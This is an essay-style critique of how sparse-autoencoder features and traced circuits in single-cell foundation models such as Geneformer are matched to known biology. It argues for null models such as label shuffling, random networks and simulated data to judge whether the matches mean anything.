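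A cell preparing to divide must copy its DNA, and it makes many of its repair proteins at the same time. A growing culture like K562 contains some cells copying DNA or dividing and others doing neither, so the genes for replication, repair and division tend to rise and fall together. A layer-0 feature in the first atlas by Kendiukhov fits this pattern. Its top genes include MCM4 and MCM6, which help copy DNA, and RAD51, which repairs it.

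Suppose that Geneformer has learned this pattern and nothing about damage. Some early directions would indicate that a cell is dividing, and an enrichment test may label them "DNA repair" or "DNA damage response" because their gene lists include repair genes. Later layers would use these directions to predict other division genes. If Kendiukhov removed one of the directions, the later layers would have less evidence that the cell is dividing, and their division features would become less active. That would produce strong edges from "DNA damage" features to "G2/M transition" features, with dozens of shared terms. The terms that the two damage features in the table share do include mitotic regulation and the spindle checkpoint, which are part of cell division.

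Both explanations predict the cascade, so its presence does little to decide between them. Three other details of the study might seem to favour the damage explanation.

Kendiukhov found 300 edges from DNA damage features to cell-cycle features across all the experiments, and in every one the damage feature is in the earlier layer. This does not confirm, as Kendiukhov claims, that the order of Geneformer's layers encodes the order of events in the cell, because the tracing method measures effects only in layers after the source, so every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one. The result could not have come out differently, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A real test would compare the number of edges from early damage features to late cell-cycle features with the number from early cell-cycle features to late damage features. Such reversals are common in the graph as a whole,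 where Kendiukhov counts 499 pairs of processes with edges in both directions.

The edge from layer 0 to layer 17 is supposed to be a "skip connection" that bypasses the feature at layer 5. But when Kendiukhov removes the layer-0 feature, the layer-5 feature also changes, which in turn affects layer 17. The measured effect combines every route between the two layers. To show that some of it bypasses layer 5, one would have to remove the layer-0 feature while holding the layer-5 feature at its original value.

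Kendiukhov calls negative edges "inhibitory" and finds that they make up 80.1% of the graph. In biology, A inhibits B if more A means less B, so removing A should raise B. But a negative edge from A to B means that B falls when A is removed. As Kendiukhov also explains, A supplies something that B needs. In biological terms such an edge looks more like activation, so the 80.1% figure is not evidence of how much inhibition there is in cells.

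This matters for the cascade because DNA damage holds cells back from division. If the damage feature represented that restraint and the G2/M feature represented cells going ahead with division, removing the damage feature should have raised the G2/M feature. The G2/M feature fell instead, as co-expression predicts. The damage interpretation could still be right, because cells stuck at the checkpoint may keep making the RNA typical of that stage, and the G2/M feature might respond to them. But the interpretation is then compatible with either a rise or a fall, so the fall that Kendiukhov observed doesn't support it.

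A later experiment fits co-expression somewhat better. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed features three at a time and divided the joint effect by the sum of the three separate effects. The ratio would be close to 1 if the features carried separate information. Two sets of three mitosis features gave 0.585 and 0.594, so the features in each set share much of their information. A set that mixed DNA damage and mitosis features gave 0.556. The damage features therefore overlapped with the mitosis features at least as much as mitosis features overlap with one another, as one would expect if both labels described one signal. But this was only one set, and sets of metabolism or vesicle-transport features gave similar ratios (0.548 to 0.669). Kendiukhov didn't test a set of features from unrelated pathways, so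 Geneformer's features may all be this redundant.

The two explanations make different predictions about cells that are damaged and have stopped dividing. In cells with a working p53 protein, radiation switches on damage-response genes and lowers the expression of many division genes. The layer-0 feature should therefore become more active in irradiated cells if it represents damage, and less active if it represents division. K562 cells would be a poor choice for this experiment because they lack working p53, but many other human cell lines have it. Kendiukhov traced the circuits only in unirradiated cells. Kendiukhov also checked the circuits against CRISPRi data and found that they predicted the direction of a gene's response barely better than chance, which led him to conclude that the models mainly encode co-expression.

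### A nervous system hub in leukaemia cells

One match in the same graph is hard to take at face value. Feature F146 at layer 0 is labelled "nervous system development", and Kendiukhov calls it the most biologically connected hub in Geneformer. It appears in seven of the ten edges with the most shared terms. Its targets include features for endosomes (compartments that sort material inside the cell), the Golgi apparatus, and the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins. Kendiukhov points out that neurons depend heavily on these systems, and that Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases involve a build-up of proteins the cell has failed to clear.

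All of this is true of neurons, but the experiment included none. Kendiukhov used only K562 leukaemia cells, both to train these autoencoders and to trace the edges. Geneformer's training data did include brain cells, so the model may well represent something about neurons. But an autoencoder found F146 as a direction in Geneformer's activations on leukaemia cells, and whatever makes it active there is happening in those cells.

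A simpler explanation doesn't require neurons. "Nervous system development" is a very broad category that includes many genes active in all kinds of cells, and the database pathways for neurodegenerative disease list many proteasome and mitochondrial genes. A feature for ordinary protein turnover could therefore receive many neural labels. Its edges would then connect it to other protein turnover features, which would also explain why F146 shares about 140 terms with each of its main targets. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

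If F146 had been labeled "muscle development", one could have pointed out that muscle also depends on protein turnover, and the same goes for the liver. Since a good explanation is available for almost any label, finding one for this label is very weak evidence that the label is correct.

Across all the study's experiments, 80.5% of the edges with labels at both ends connect processes that the reference map of known biology doesn't link. Kendiukhov lists these as candidate discoveries, which is fair, since a model might reveal something new. But if matching edges show that Geneformer has learned biology, and the others are possible discoveries, then no pattern of edges could have counted against the model. Gould and Lewontin made the same complaint about explanations of traits that looked badly designed.

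### Is 52.9% more than chance?

Individual edges can mislead, so the study also gives an overall figure. Of the main experiment's 31,176 edges with labels at both ends, 16,507 (52.9%) connect features that share at least one database term. Kendiukhov writes that this is far above chance, "given the thousands of possible ontology terms", but doesn't calculate the rate expected by chance.

Another figure in the study shows why that calculation is worth doing. To validate the edges, Kendiukhov compared their targets with those of a co-activation graph, which links features that tend to be active together. Between 91% and 95% of the edge targets also appear in the co-activation graph, and Kendiukhov concludes that this "validates both methods". But the co-activation graph includes almost every feature. At layer 5, its targets include 4,101 of the 4,576 active features, so an active feature picked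 at random would have an 89.6% chance of being among them.

| Source and target layers | Overlap in the study | Overlap for features picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 5 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 → 11 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 → 17 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

The agreement between the two graphs is therefore almost exactly what chance would give, and it doesn't validate either of them.

For the shared labels, the chance level is harder to work out because it depends on how many labels each feature has. Kendiukhov chose source features that had a lot of them. The edge from F3717 to a damage-response feature at layer 1 shares 113 terms, so both of those features have at least 113. Labelled features at layer 0 have about nine on average. Suppose that a source has 100 labels, a target has nine, and each set is a random draw from N equally common labels. The probability that they share at least one is

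```
P(share) = 1 − C(N − 100, 9) / C(N, 9)
```

With 5,000 labels to draw from, the probability of a match by chance is about 17%, so 52.9% would be impressive. With 1,000 labels, that probability rises to about 61%, and 52.9% would be slightly less than chance. Chance would equal 52.9% at roughly 1,250 labels.

The thousands of terms in the databases are far from independent. A list of genes enriched for mitosis will usually also be enriched for nuclear division, chromosome segregation, and the corresponding pathways in Reactome and KEGG, so the number of effectively independent labels must be well below the number of terms. Some labels are also much more common than others. If 30% of the targets had a broad label such as "cell cycle", a source with that label would share it with about 30% of its targets even if the edges were random.

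Two results suggest that the labels account for much of the 52.9% figure. The share is almost the same in scGPT (53.0%), although its strongest hubs concern quite different biology. And when Kendiukhov used the autoencoders trained on several tissues and replaced the K562 cells with cells from human tissues, the number of edges fell from 8,298 to 5,098 and the effect sizes shrank, but the share hardly changed (68.8% and 68.5%). Kendiukhov concludes from this that the share is a property of the feature dictionary and not of the cells, and suggests elsewhere in the paper that the hierarchical structure of the databases makes about half of connected pairs share a term. If that is right, much of the 52.9% could appear however the features were connected.

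The share was higher with the multi-tissue autoencoders, 68.8% against 52.9% on the same K562 cells. Their features may separate biological processes more cleanly, as Kendiukhov believes, or the features involved may have more labels each. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing networks that read tissue images. A network with more features has "mechanically more chances to match", so the benchmark sorts every network's features into the same number of groups before scoring them.

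Shuffling the labels would show how often connected features share a term by chance. The edges would stay fixed, and within each layer, each feature's complete set of labels would move to another feature that has a similar number of labels and is active about as often. Moving complete sets preserves the overlap between terms like "mitosis" and "nuclear division", and matching the number of labels preserves the advantage of heavily labelled sources. Each of a thousand shuffles would give a new percentage of edges whose two ends share a term. If the shuffled graphs average around 50%, the 52.9% is almost no evidence about Geneformer's wiring. If they average 20%, the edges do favour features with related labels.

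Kendiukhov did not run this control for the 52.9% figure. The study's only permutation test was on the number of process pairs that Geneformer and scGPT share, which was 1,142, compared with an average of 107.3 over 1,000 shuffles. Shuffling takes little compute because it requires no further runs of the network. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used it on a language model to check the largest difference in any feature's average activity between two groups of texts. The real difference was 31.55. In 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

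Co-expression could explain even a clear result, because features that respond to co-expressed genes tend to have related labels and to affect one another. To test for more than co-expression, one could compare each connected pair of features with an unconnected pair that is active together just as often. If the connected pairs still shared more labels, the wiring would contain some biology that co-activation alone doesn't explain.

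## How often does a plausible story appear where there is no mechanism?

Researchers can measure how often matches occur without a mechanism by running their usual analysis on data or a network known to lack it. Statisticians call such a comparison case a null model. It supplies the rate of matches when the claim is false, which is the hardest part of a likelihood ratio to guess. Geneticists tried this with enrichment tests more than a decade before Kendiukhov's atlas.

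### Natural selection in simulated flies

When a helpful mutation spreads quickly through a population, the DNA on either side of it spreads too, which leaves an unusual pattern of variation there. Geneticists scan genomes for this pattern and list the genes they find in those regions. If the functions of these genes suit the history of the species, they often count this in favour of the scan. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling* (2012), Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues tried this procedure on fruit flies that had never undergone selection.

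The researchers simulated 100 data sets, each containing 40 fruit fly X chromosomes from a population in which mutations spread purely by chance. The population had gone through a bottleneck, a sharp temporary fall in numbers, as European fruit flies probably did. Bottlenecks can produce the same pattern of variation as selection. The researchers used a common program, SweepFinder, to score 10,000 evenly spaced points along the chromosome, and kept the top 0.5%. They then looked up the real fly genes at or near those positions and found an average of 43 per data set, all of them false positives. The scan would have produced candidates whatever the flies' history, because the cut-off always keeps the top 0.5%.

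An enrichment test found at least one significant category in 77 of the 100 simulated data sets. The average was 5.19 categories, and one had 25. The same analysis of real flies from North Carolina found nine, which is not unusual, since 16 of the simulated data sets had more than ten.

Pavlidis and colleagues also varied the simulation and the scan. Recombination, in the table, is the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations.

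| Source of the gene list | At least one significant category | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations without selection | 77% | 64% |
| Same, with a tenth of the recombination | 69% | 43% |
| Same, with ten times the recombination | 81% | 70% |
| Same as the first row, with a different scan (the ω statistic) | 83% | 62% |
| Random sets of 50 genes | 34% | 9% |

Even random sets produced significant results more often than a 5% threshold might suggest. The software corrects for multiple testing within each database separately, so each database has its own chance of a false positive. Eight independent databases at 5% each would be enough to produce the 34%. But random sets had only 0.5 significant categories on average, about a tenth as many as the lists from the scan.

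The test treats every gene as equally likely to get onto the list, which isn't true in a scan. Pavlidis and colleagues suggest two reasons. Genes with related functions sometimes sit next to each other on a chromosome, and neighbouring stretches of DNA share much of their history, so a scan may pick up several related genes at once. Long genes are also more likely to contain a high-scoring point, and some functional categories consist largely of long genes.

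The paper's own figures favour gene length over clustering as the main cause of the enriched lists. High-scoring points were unevenly spread along the chromosome in 99 of 100 simulations when recombination was cut to a tenth, but in only nine when it was raised tenfold. If clustering were the main cause, the low-recombination simulations should have produced many more enriched lists, but they produced slightly fewer.

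The labels in Kendiukhov's atlas have the same weakness. Any property that raises a feature's average activation on a group of related genes, such as being active in the same cells, will produce an enriched list. The fly study shows how large the effect can be when the property (gene length) is unrelated to the claim researchers want to test.

Pavlidis and colleagues then searched the literature for reasons why selection might have favoured the three highest-scoring genes from the first data set when flies moved from Africa to Europe, and found reasons for all three. Starvation lowers the activity of CG15211, and light affects it too, so the gene could have helped flies cope with new habitats and different day lengths. The protein made by CG8188 interacts with the proteins made by *timeless* and *diminutive*, two genes that other researchers had already reported to be under selection outside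 Africa. CG6788 becomes more active after a fungal infection, which suggests a role in immunity.

The facts in these stories are real, but there was no selection. The researchers set out to write convincing stories, so three successes out of three don't measure how often a scientist would be fooled by accident. They do show that people can write a convincing story about genes that nobody chose for their biology. Most genes do something important, and a gene with no known function usually interacts with a gene whose function is known. As the paper puts it, "A null hypothesis for what 'makes sense' does not exist." It recommends, among other things, listing the candidate genes before the scan, so that the scan could fail to find them.

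### A cancer network with the labels built in

P-NET is a neural network that uses the mutations in a prostate tumour to predict whether the cancer has spread. Its units stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and its connections follow a pathway database. P-NET's developers trained it on data from 1,013 patients, then used DeepLIFT to score each unit's importance. They interpreted the highest-scoring units as the genes and pathways behind metastasis. Every unit matches known biology because the developers wired the network that way, so the claim about metastasis depends entirely on the scores.

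Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only its random starting weights. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original. Many importance scores stayed close to the published ones, but others changed, and in the last two layers the unit that had ranked first usually ranked second. Scores were far less stable in DTox, a similar network for predicting drug toxicity. The correlation between the scores of two retrained DTox networks ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so the most important pathways in one network could be the least important in another.

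Next, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data. In the first, every gene was mutated and had extra copies in all the metastatic tumours, and was normal in all the others. Any single gene could then predict the outcome perfectly, so there was no reason to score one gene above another. In the second, they kept the real mutations but shuffled the labels, which left nothing to learn about metastasis. The networks trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance on new patients, with an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC measures how well a ranking separates true cases from false ones, and a perfect score is 1.

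In both cases some units still scored much higher than others, and they were largely the same units each time the researchers retrained the network. The scores from shuffled labels were about as large as the real ones and correlated with them at r = 0.48, compared with 0.25 for perfect inputs. Retraining on the real data could not have exposed this problem, because a bias caused by the wiring appears in every retrained copy.

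The units that benefit are hubs. Suppose one pathway unit receives signals from 500 genes and another receives signals from only five. If every gene is equally informative, the first unit carries far more information, so the network can rely on it more. If the labels are random, the network fits chance patterns in the training data, and the first unit carries more of those. P-NET's developers tried to correct for this by adjusting each score for the unit's number of direct connections. But the scores depended more on how many routes through the whole network passed through a unit, which the adjustment doesn't capture.

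In the first layer, each unit stands for a gene and has the same three inputs (mutation, extra copies and lost copies), so any advantage must come from the pathways it feeds into. TP53, one of the most studied genes in cancer, belongs to many pathways. Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted each gene's average score under shuffled labels from its average score on the real data, and the result for TP53 was negative. The results stayed strongly positive for AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, and for MDM4, whose role P-NET's developers had supported with laboratory experiments.

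P-NET's high score for TP53 is no evidence that the gene is important in prostate cancer, since TP53 scores at least as highly when the labels are meaningless. The gene may still be important, but the score doesn't show it. A reader who saw TP53 near the top of the original ranking would probably have taken this as a sign that P-NET had learned something about cancer.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny partly justify their correction by noting that AR's role in prostate cancer is well established, but this is another match with known biology and so is a weak test. Their second check doesn't depend on expectations about particular genes. They trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers and compared the importance scores. Correlations between cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Much of the apparent shared biology of metastasis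 therefore probably came from the wiring that the networks share. However, subtracting one noisy score from another can also lower a correlation, so the drop doesn't prove that the remaining differences between the cancers are real.

The wiring does seem to help prediction. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a review of 86 papers on such networks, cites a study in which P-NET's predictions became clearly worse when the connections were random. But in another study it cites, a pathway-based network for drug response did about as well as an ordinary network of the same depth and sparsity. Even if real pathways help P-NET predict metastasis, its importance scores can still be misleading about which pathways its predictions depend on.

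Few developers would have noticed the problem. Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked at 25 biology-inspired models and found replicate networks for only one and a comparison to shuffled labels for only one other.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

An obvious null model for a sparse autoencoder is a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of several random versions of each model. One version had Pythia's weights from before training. Two others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, but one of the two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input.

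They then scored a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1, read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens in a set of passages. The model's AUROC on this task is the feature's interpretability score.

In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so a high average score was no evidence that the features came from anything the model had learned. Llama scored close to chance on a further control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the task was not trivially easy.

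That control also suggests why the random networks did so well. In a normal network, "cat" starts from the same vector each time, and random layers transform that vector fairly consistently. An autoencoder can give the result its own feature, and "responds to the word *cat*" correctly describes that feature. When "cat" gets a different vector every time, the autoencoder has no consistent pattern to find.

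Heap and colleagues support this with simple algebra. Suppose the inputs are x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of values, mostly zero, and D holds a direction for each value. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise. This changes the directions but leaves the same sparse values z for an autoencoder to recover. In toy experiments, random two-layer networks made even unstructured inputs easier to describe with a few features. Some of the structure may therefore come from the data and some from the network's design, and the researchers leave open which matters more.

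The trained and random networks do differ in other ways. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

```
H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)
```

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. Entropy generally stayed lower in the random models, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

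High entropy alone isn't enough. The control with a new vector for each token had consistently high entropy because its features responded to unrelated tokens. The trained models differ in that their features are spread over many tokens but can still be described.

Some earlier studies had found a clear gap between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and others in which interpretability scores separated the two well in single-layer transformers. This fits Heap and colleagues' own results, since random versions of the smaller Pythia models also scored relatively low. They also cite work by Karvonen and others on chess networks, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so a feature for that one token already looks meaningful. But a chess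 concept such as a fork depends on several pieces at once, and there is no reason to expect a random network to represent it.

Proteins seem to be more like chess in this respect. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the features matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, but hundreds matched individual amino acids, which are ESM-2's tokens. The shuffled ESM-2 therefore behaved much like the random Pythia models, and a scoring method that counted "responds to glycine" as a success would have rated it highly. The Swiss-Prot test was harder to pass because a binding site or a domain depends on the surrounding sequence.

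This is some of the best evidence that a biological match can reflect what a model has learned. But it comes from the smallest version of ESM-2, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller Pythia models.

An untrained Geneformer might do better on an enrichment test than the shuffled ESM-2 did on Swiss-Prot, because its input already contains co-expression. Each cell's list includes only the genes active in that cell. Attention mixes the vectors of these genes, so even with random weights, the vectors of all the genes in a dividing cell would share a component. If an autoencoder gave this component its own feature, the feature would be active on every gene in a dividing cell, including genes that have nothing to do with division. But MKI67 and CENPF appear mostly in the lists of dividing cells, while other genes appear in the lists of all kinds of cells, so MKI67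 and CENPF would have some of the highest average activations. The top 20 genes would be largely mitosis genes, and the feature would get the label "mitosis".

This prediction is untested but easy to test. It would take one set of autoencoders trained on a randomised Geneformer, with the same 2,000 cells and databases. If few of the features got labels, the atlas's 52.4% would be much stronger evidence than it is now.

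### Autoencoders with random parts

Another kind of control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. It tests whether the dictionary has found directions the network uses or whether almost any directions would have looked as good. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In the first, the features' directions were random and fixed during training. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the third, the directions could change freely, but random weights determined which inputs activated each feature.

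These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether changing a feature makes a precise change in the model's output. They reconstructed the activations somewhat less well (0.79 against 0.85).

The second version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction. In Gemma's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The autoencoder can therefore move each feature a long way towards something meaningful without breaking the rule. Even when the directions are fixed, training can still adjust when each feature becomes active, which is what the interpretability score measures. The results therefore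 show that a good score is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the directions the model uses, but they don't show that the features are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 possible directions, and each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as happens in real networks, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common.

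The fourth design, which keeps the k highest scores for each input, did best, recovering 43% of the directions in this setting and 99.9% when all the directions were equally common. Kendiukhov used this design for the Geneformer atlas, which is somewhat reassuring. The atlas's autoencoder explained 83.9% of the variance at layer 0, but that figure doesn't measure what share of Geneformer's own directions it found, and rare biological processes are probably the ones it would miss.

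For single-cell models, the result by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier is more worrying than any of these, because random directions received pathway labels at least as often as trained features did. The language-model results show that the problem is not limited to biological data.

### Naming random sets of genes

Researchers increasingly use language models to name the function that a list of genes shares, either alongside an enrichment test or instead of one. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost anything, so it matters whether it will report that a list has no common theme. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) gave five models both real gene sets from Gene Ontology and random ones, and asked for a name, the reasoning behind it and a level of confidence.

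GPT-4 confidently gave the official name or a more general one for 73% of the real sets, and it assigned zero confidence to random sets, in effect declining to name them. Gemini Pro and Mixtral could also name real sets but were confident about random ones too. Llama 2 did poorly overall. These models are now old, so the results are little guide to how current ones would do, but they show why a language model's naming needs to be tested on random sets. An answer of "cell adhesion" was more informative from GPT-4 than from Gemini Pro, even when Gemini Pro was correct, because GPT-4 would probably have expressed no confidence in a random list.

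Hu and colleagues also gave the models gene sets from laboratory data. For 32% of these, GPT-4 suggested functions that standard enrichment analysis had not reported, and independent reviewers could verify most of them. A language model can draw on much more of the literature than a database of gene sets contains, which helps it find real functions but would also help it explain a false positive, as the literature search in the fly study did.

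For Geneformer's features, a random gene list is as easy to beat here as in Fisher's test, because a good language model should confidently name even a feature that reflects only co-expression.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using standard analysis methods of the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests to show what happens without it.

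In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a worse form of the same problem. They list studies in which almost every popular method, including autoencoders and circuit discovery, produced believable explanations of random networks. Correcting for multiple tests would have been enough in the salmon study, but they argue that it isn't enough for neural networks because several incompatible explanations often fit the same network equally well.

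As a minimum, they propose comparing each finding with the same analysis of random networks:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)
    / (1 + number of random networks)
```

Researchers used probes to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing. But when the researchers compared BERT with 20 versions that had random weights, no layer was significantly better. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single random network that did as well as BERT would make a result non-significant. BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers, and a comparison with more random networks might have confirmed this.

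The test rejects some findings but not all, as a useful control should. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, BERT's middle layers still did significantly better than the random networks, although by a much smaller margin than over guessing.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They want researchers to test an explanation against explicit alternative accounts of what the network might be computing. For Geneformer, the most important alternative is co-expression, which researchers could test with a control much like the flies without selection. They would generate artificial cells in which genes vary together as they do in real cells but no gene controls another. They would then train a small Geneformer on these cells and repeat the whole analysis, including the autoencoders, the labels and the circuit tracing.

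If the features labelled "DNA damage response" in this network affected those labelled "G2/M transition" about as strongly as they do in the real Geneformer, the original edge would be no evidence that Geneformer represents a checkpoint, since the artificial cells have none. If the edge were much weaker in this network, simple co-expression would not be enough to explain the original. The conclusion would depend on how realistic the artificial cells were. A simulation that reproduced only the correlations between pairs of genes would leave out differences between cell types and stages of division. The real Geneformer could then show a stronger edge because it had learned those differences, without having learned which gene controls which.

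## What happens when researchers select features because they match?

Researchers prefer to name, trace and publish the features that match known biology, because those are the easiest to interpret. In the circuit-tracing study, for example, Kendiukhov traced only features with rich labels. Selecting features this way can make a match less informative. But people also blame selection when the match was never very informative.

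### Weak proxies and Goodhart's law

Researchers use a biological label as a proxy for something they care about but find harder to measure. This may be the feature's role in the model's computation or a causal process in the cell.

Some proxies are weak from the start. F1573's "mitosis" label was poor evidence that Geneformer uses the feature even before anyone selected F1573. Other proxies work well until people select on them. Suppose Geneformer relied most on richly labelled features, and researchers then adjusted their dictionaries, gene lists and databases until nearly every feature had a label. Labels would then no longer help them find the important features.

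Strictly speaking, Goodhart's law covers only this loss of value. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

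If selection has made a proxy unreliable, researchers can go back to features that nobody selected, but if the proxy was weak from the start, they need a different one.

### Four ways to spoil a match

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

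The regressional form arises whenever the proxy is the goal plus noise, because selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. Suppose researchers choose the 30 best-annotated features from a dictionary of 4,608. Suppose also that annotation and true causal role are jointly normal (both follow a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) with a correlation of 0.3. The chosen features then score as follows, in standard deviations above the average.

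```
share selected            = 30 / 4,608          ≈ 0.0065
cut-off on annotation                           ≈ 2.48
average annotation        = φ(2.48) / 0.0065    ≈ 2.8
average causal role       = 0.3 × 2.8           ≈ 0.84
```

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The selection helps somewhat, since about four in five of the chosen features would have an above-average causal role. But on average only about one of the 30 would be among the 30 features with the largest causal role, so the group would be far less exceptional in its causal role than in its labels.

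The correlation across the whole dictionary is still 0.3, but it drops to about 0.09 within the chosen group because all 30 features have similarly high annotation scores. The number of labels is therefore almost useless for deciding which feature in the group matters more. This drop in correlation is the regressional Goodhart effect. The gap between 2.8 and 0.84 comes from the correlation that was already weak before selection.

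*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to correct because Bayesian reasoning gives the right estimate, which here is 0.84 instead of 2.8. That requires knowing the correlation, and the distribution of the noise also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normal noise produces only a weak effect, but noise with a much heavier tail than the goal can make the score and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. Label counts in Geneformer are very uneven, and F3717 has more than ten times as many terms as the average labelled feature in its layer. If overlapping database terms cause most of this unevenness, the most heavily labelled features could be worse choices than moderately labelled ones.

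In the extremal form, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge in winds stronger than it was built for. Something similar may happen with labels, because a feature with ten terms may well have a clearer meaning than one with none, but a feature with 140 may simply respond to genes that belong to many broad categories. F146, the "nervous system development" hub in leukaemia cells, has about 140 terms.

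Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal form with a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything. A researcher could similarly raise the share of labelled features by testing longer gene lists or adding a database, without changing the features. For the atlas, Kendiukhov tested the 20 genes that activated each feature most, and for a later study, the 50 genes whose embeddings aligned most closely with the feature's direction. Nothing suggests that Kendiukhov changed the procedure to get more labels, but the two labelling rates are not directly comparable.

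The adversarial form requires another party with its own goals. A neural network doesn't qualify, but a developer might. If a leaderboard ranked autoencoders by their matches with Swiss-Prot, developers would have a reason to tune their dictionaries and thresholds to that database. Even without cheating, if twenty teams each tried several settings and published their best results, the published match rates would overstate how well the same methods do on a new set of concepts.

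### Tracing every feature in one layer

Kendiukhov later tested the features that the preference for labelled ones had left out, in the exhaustive study mentioned earlier. The study covered all 4,065 features at Geneformer's layer 5 that were active at least 0.1% of the time. Kendiukhov removed each one, measured the effects on features at layers 6, 11 and 17, and used the same thresholds as before to decide which effects counted as edges.

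This produced 1,393,850 edges. The median feature had 284, but 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000 each. The two largest hubs were labeled "negative regulation of gene expression" (2,138 edges) and "G2/M transition" (2,098). The third largest (1,951) was one of eight hubs in the top 20 (40%) with no label in Gene Ontology, KEGG or Reactome.

Of the top 20 hubs, 60% have labels, compared with 53.8% of all features in the layer. Eight of the hubs have no label, and 20 features picked at random would include about nine. Kendiukhov writes that the 40% of hubs without labels "contrasts sharply" with the 53.8%, but the 53.8% is the share of features that have labels. The paper's conclusion that unannotated hubs "dominate" the layer is therefore too strong. Its more modest finding, that labels don't predict which features are hubs, fits the data much better.

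A rough check against these figures suggests that the correlation of 0.3 in the worked example is too high, at least for this measure of importance. If the tendency to have a label and the number of edges were related that strongly, about 17 of the top 20 hubs should have had labels, and the chance of 12 or fewer would have been less than 1%.

The study mainly shows that labels are a weak proxy for hubs. This isn't a strict example of Goodhart's law, because there is no sign that labels were a good guide to hubs before Kendiukhov selected features by them. But the selection did damage the earlier sample. Choosing only richly labelled features excluded nearly half of the layer, including eight of its 20 largest hubs.

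Some conclusions from that sample therefore need narrowing. The feature Kendiukhov called the most connected hub could only be the most connected of the labelled features that the study had traced. The finding that 52.9% of edges join features with a shared label describes edges from heavily labelled sources and may not hold for the rest of the network. Other conclusions survived, including the finding that effects weaken with distance, as the number of edges fell from 694,646 at layer 6 to 255,823 at layer 17.

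The average numbers of edges per feature are harder to compare. Kendiukhov reports 1,737 in the selected sample and 343 in the exhaustive one, but this gap doesn't establish that labelled features are much better connected, because the selected sample covered 12 later layers and the exhaustive one only three. The figure of 1,737 also comes from dividing 52,116 edges by 30 features, whereas the original study reported those edges for 120 features in four layers.

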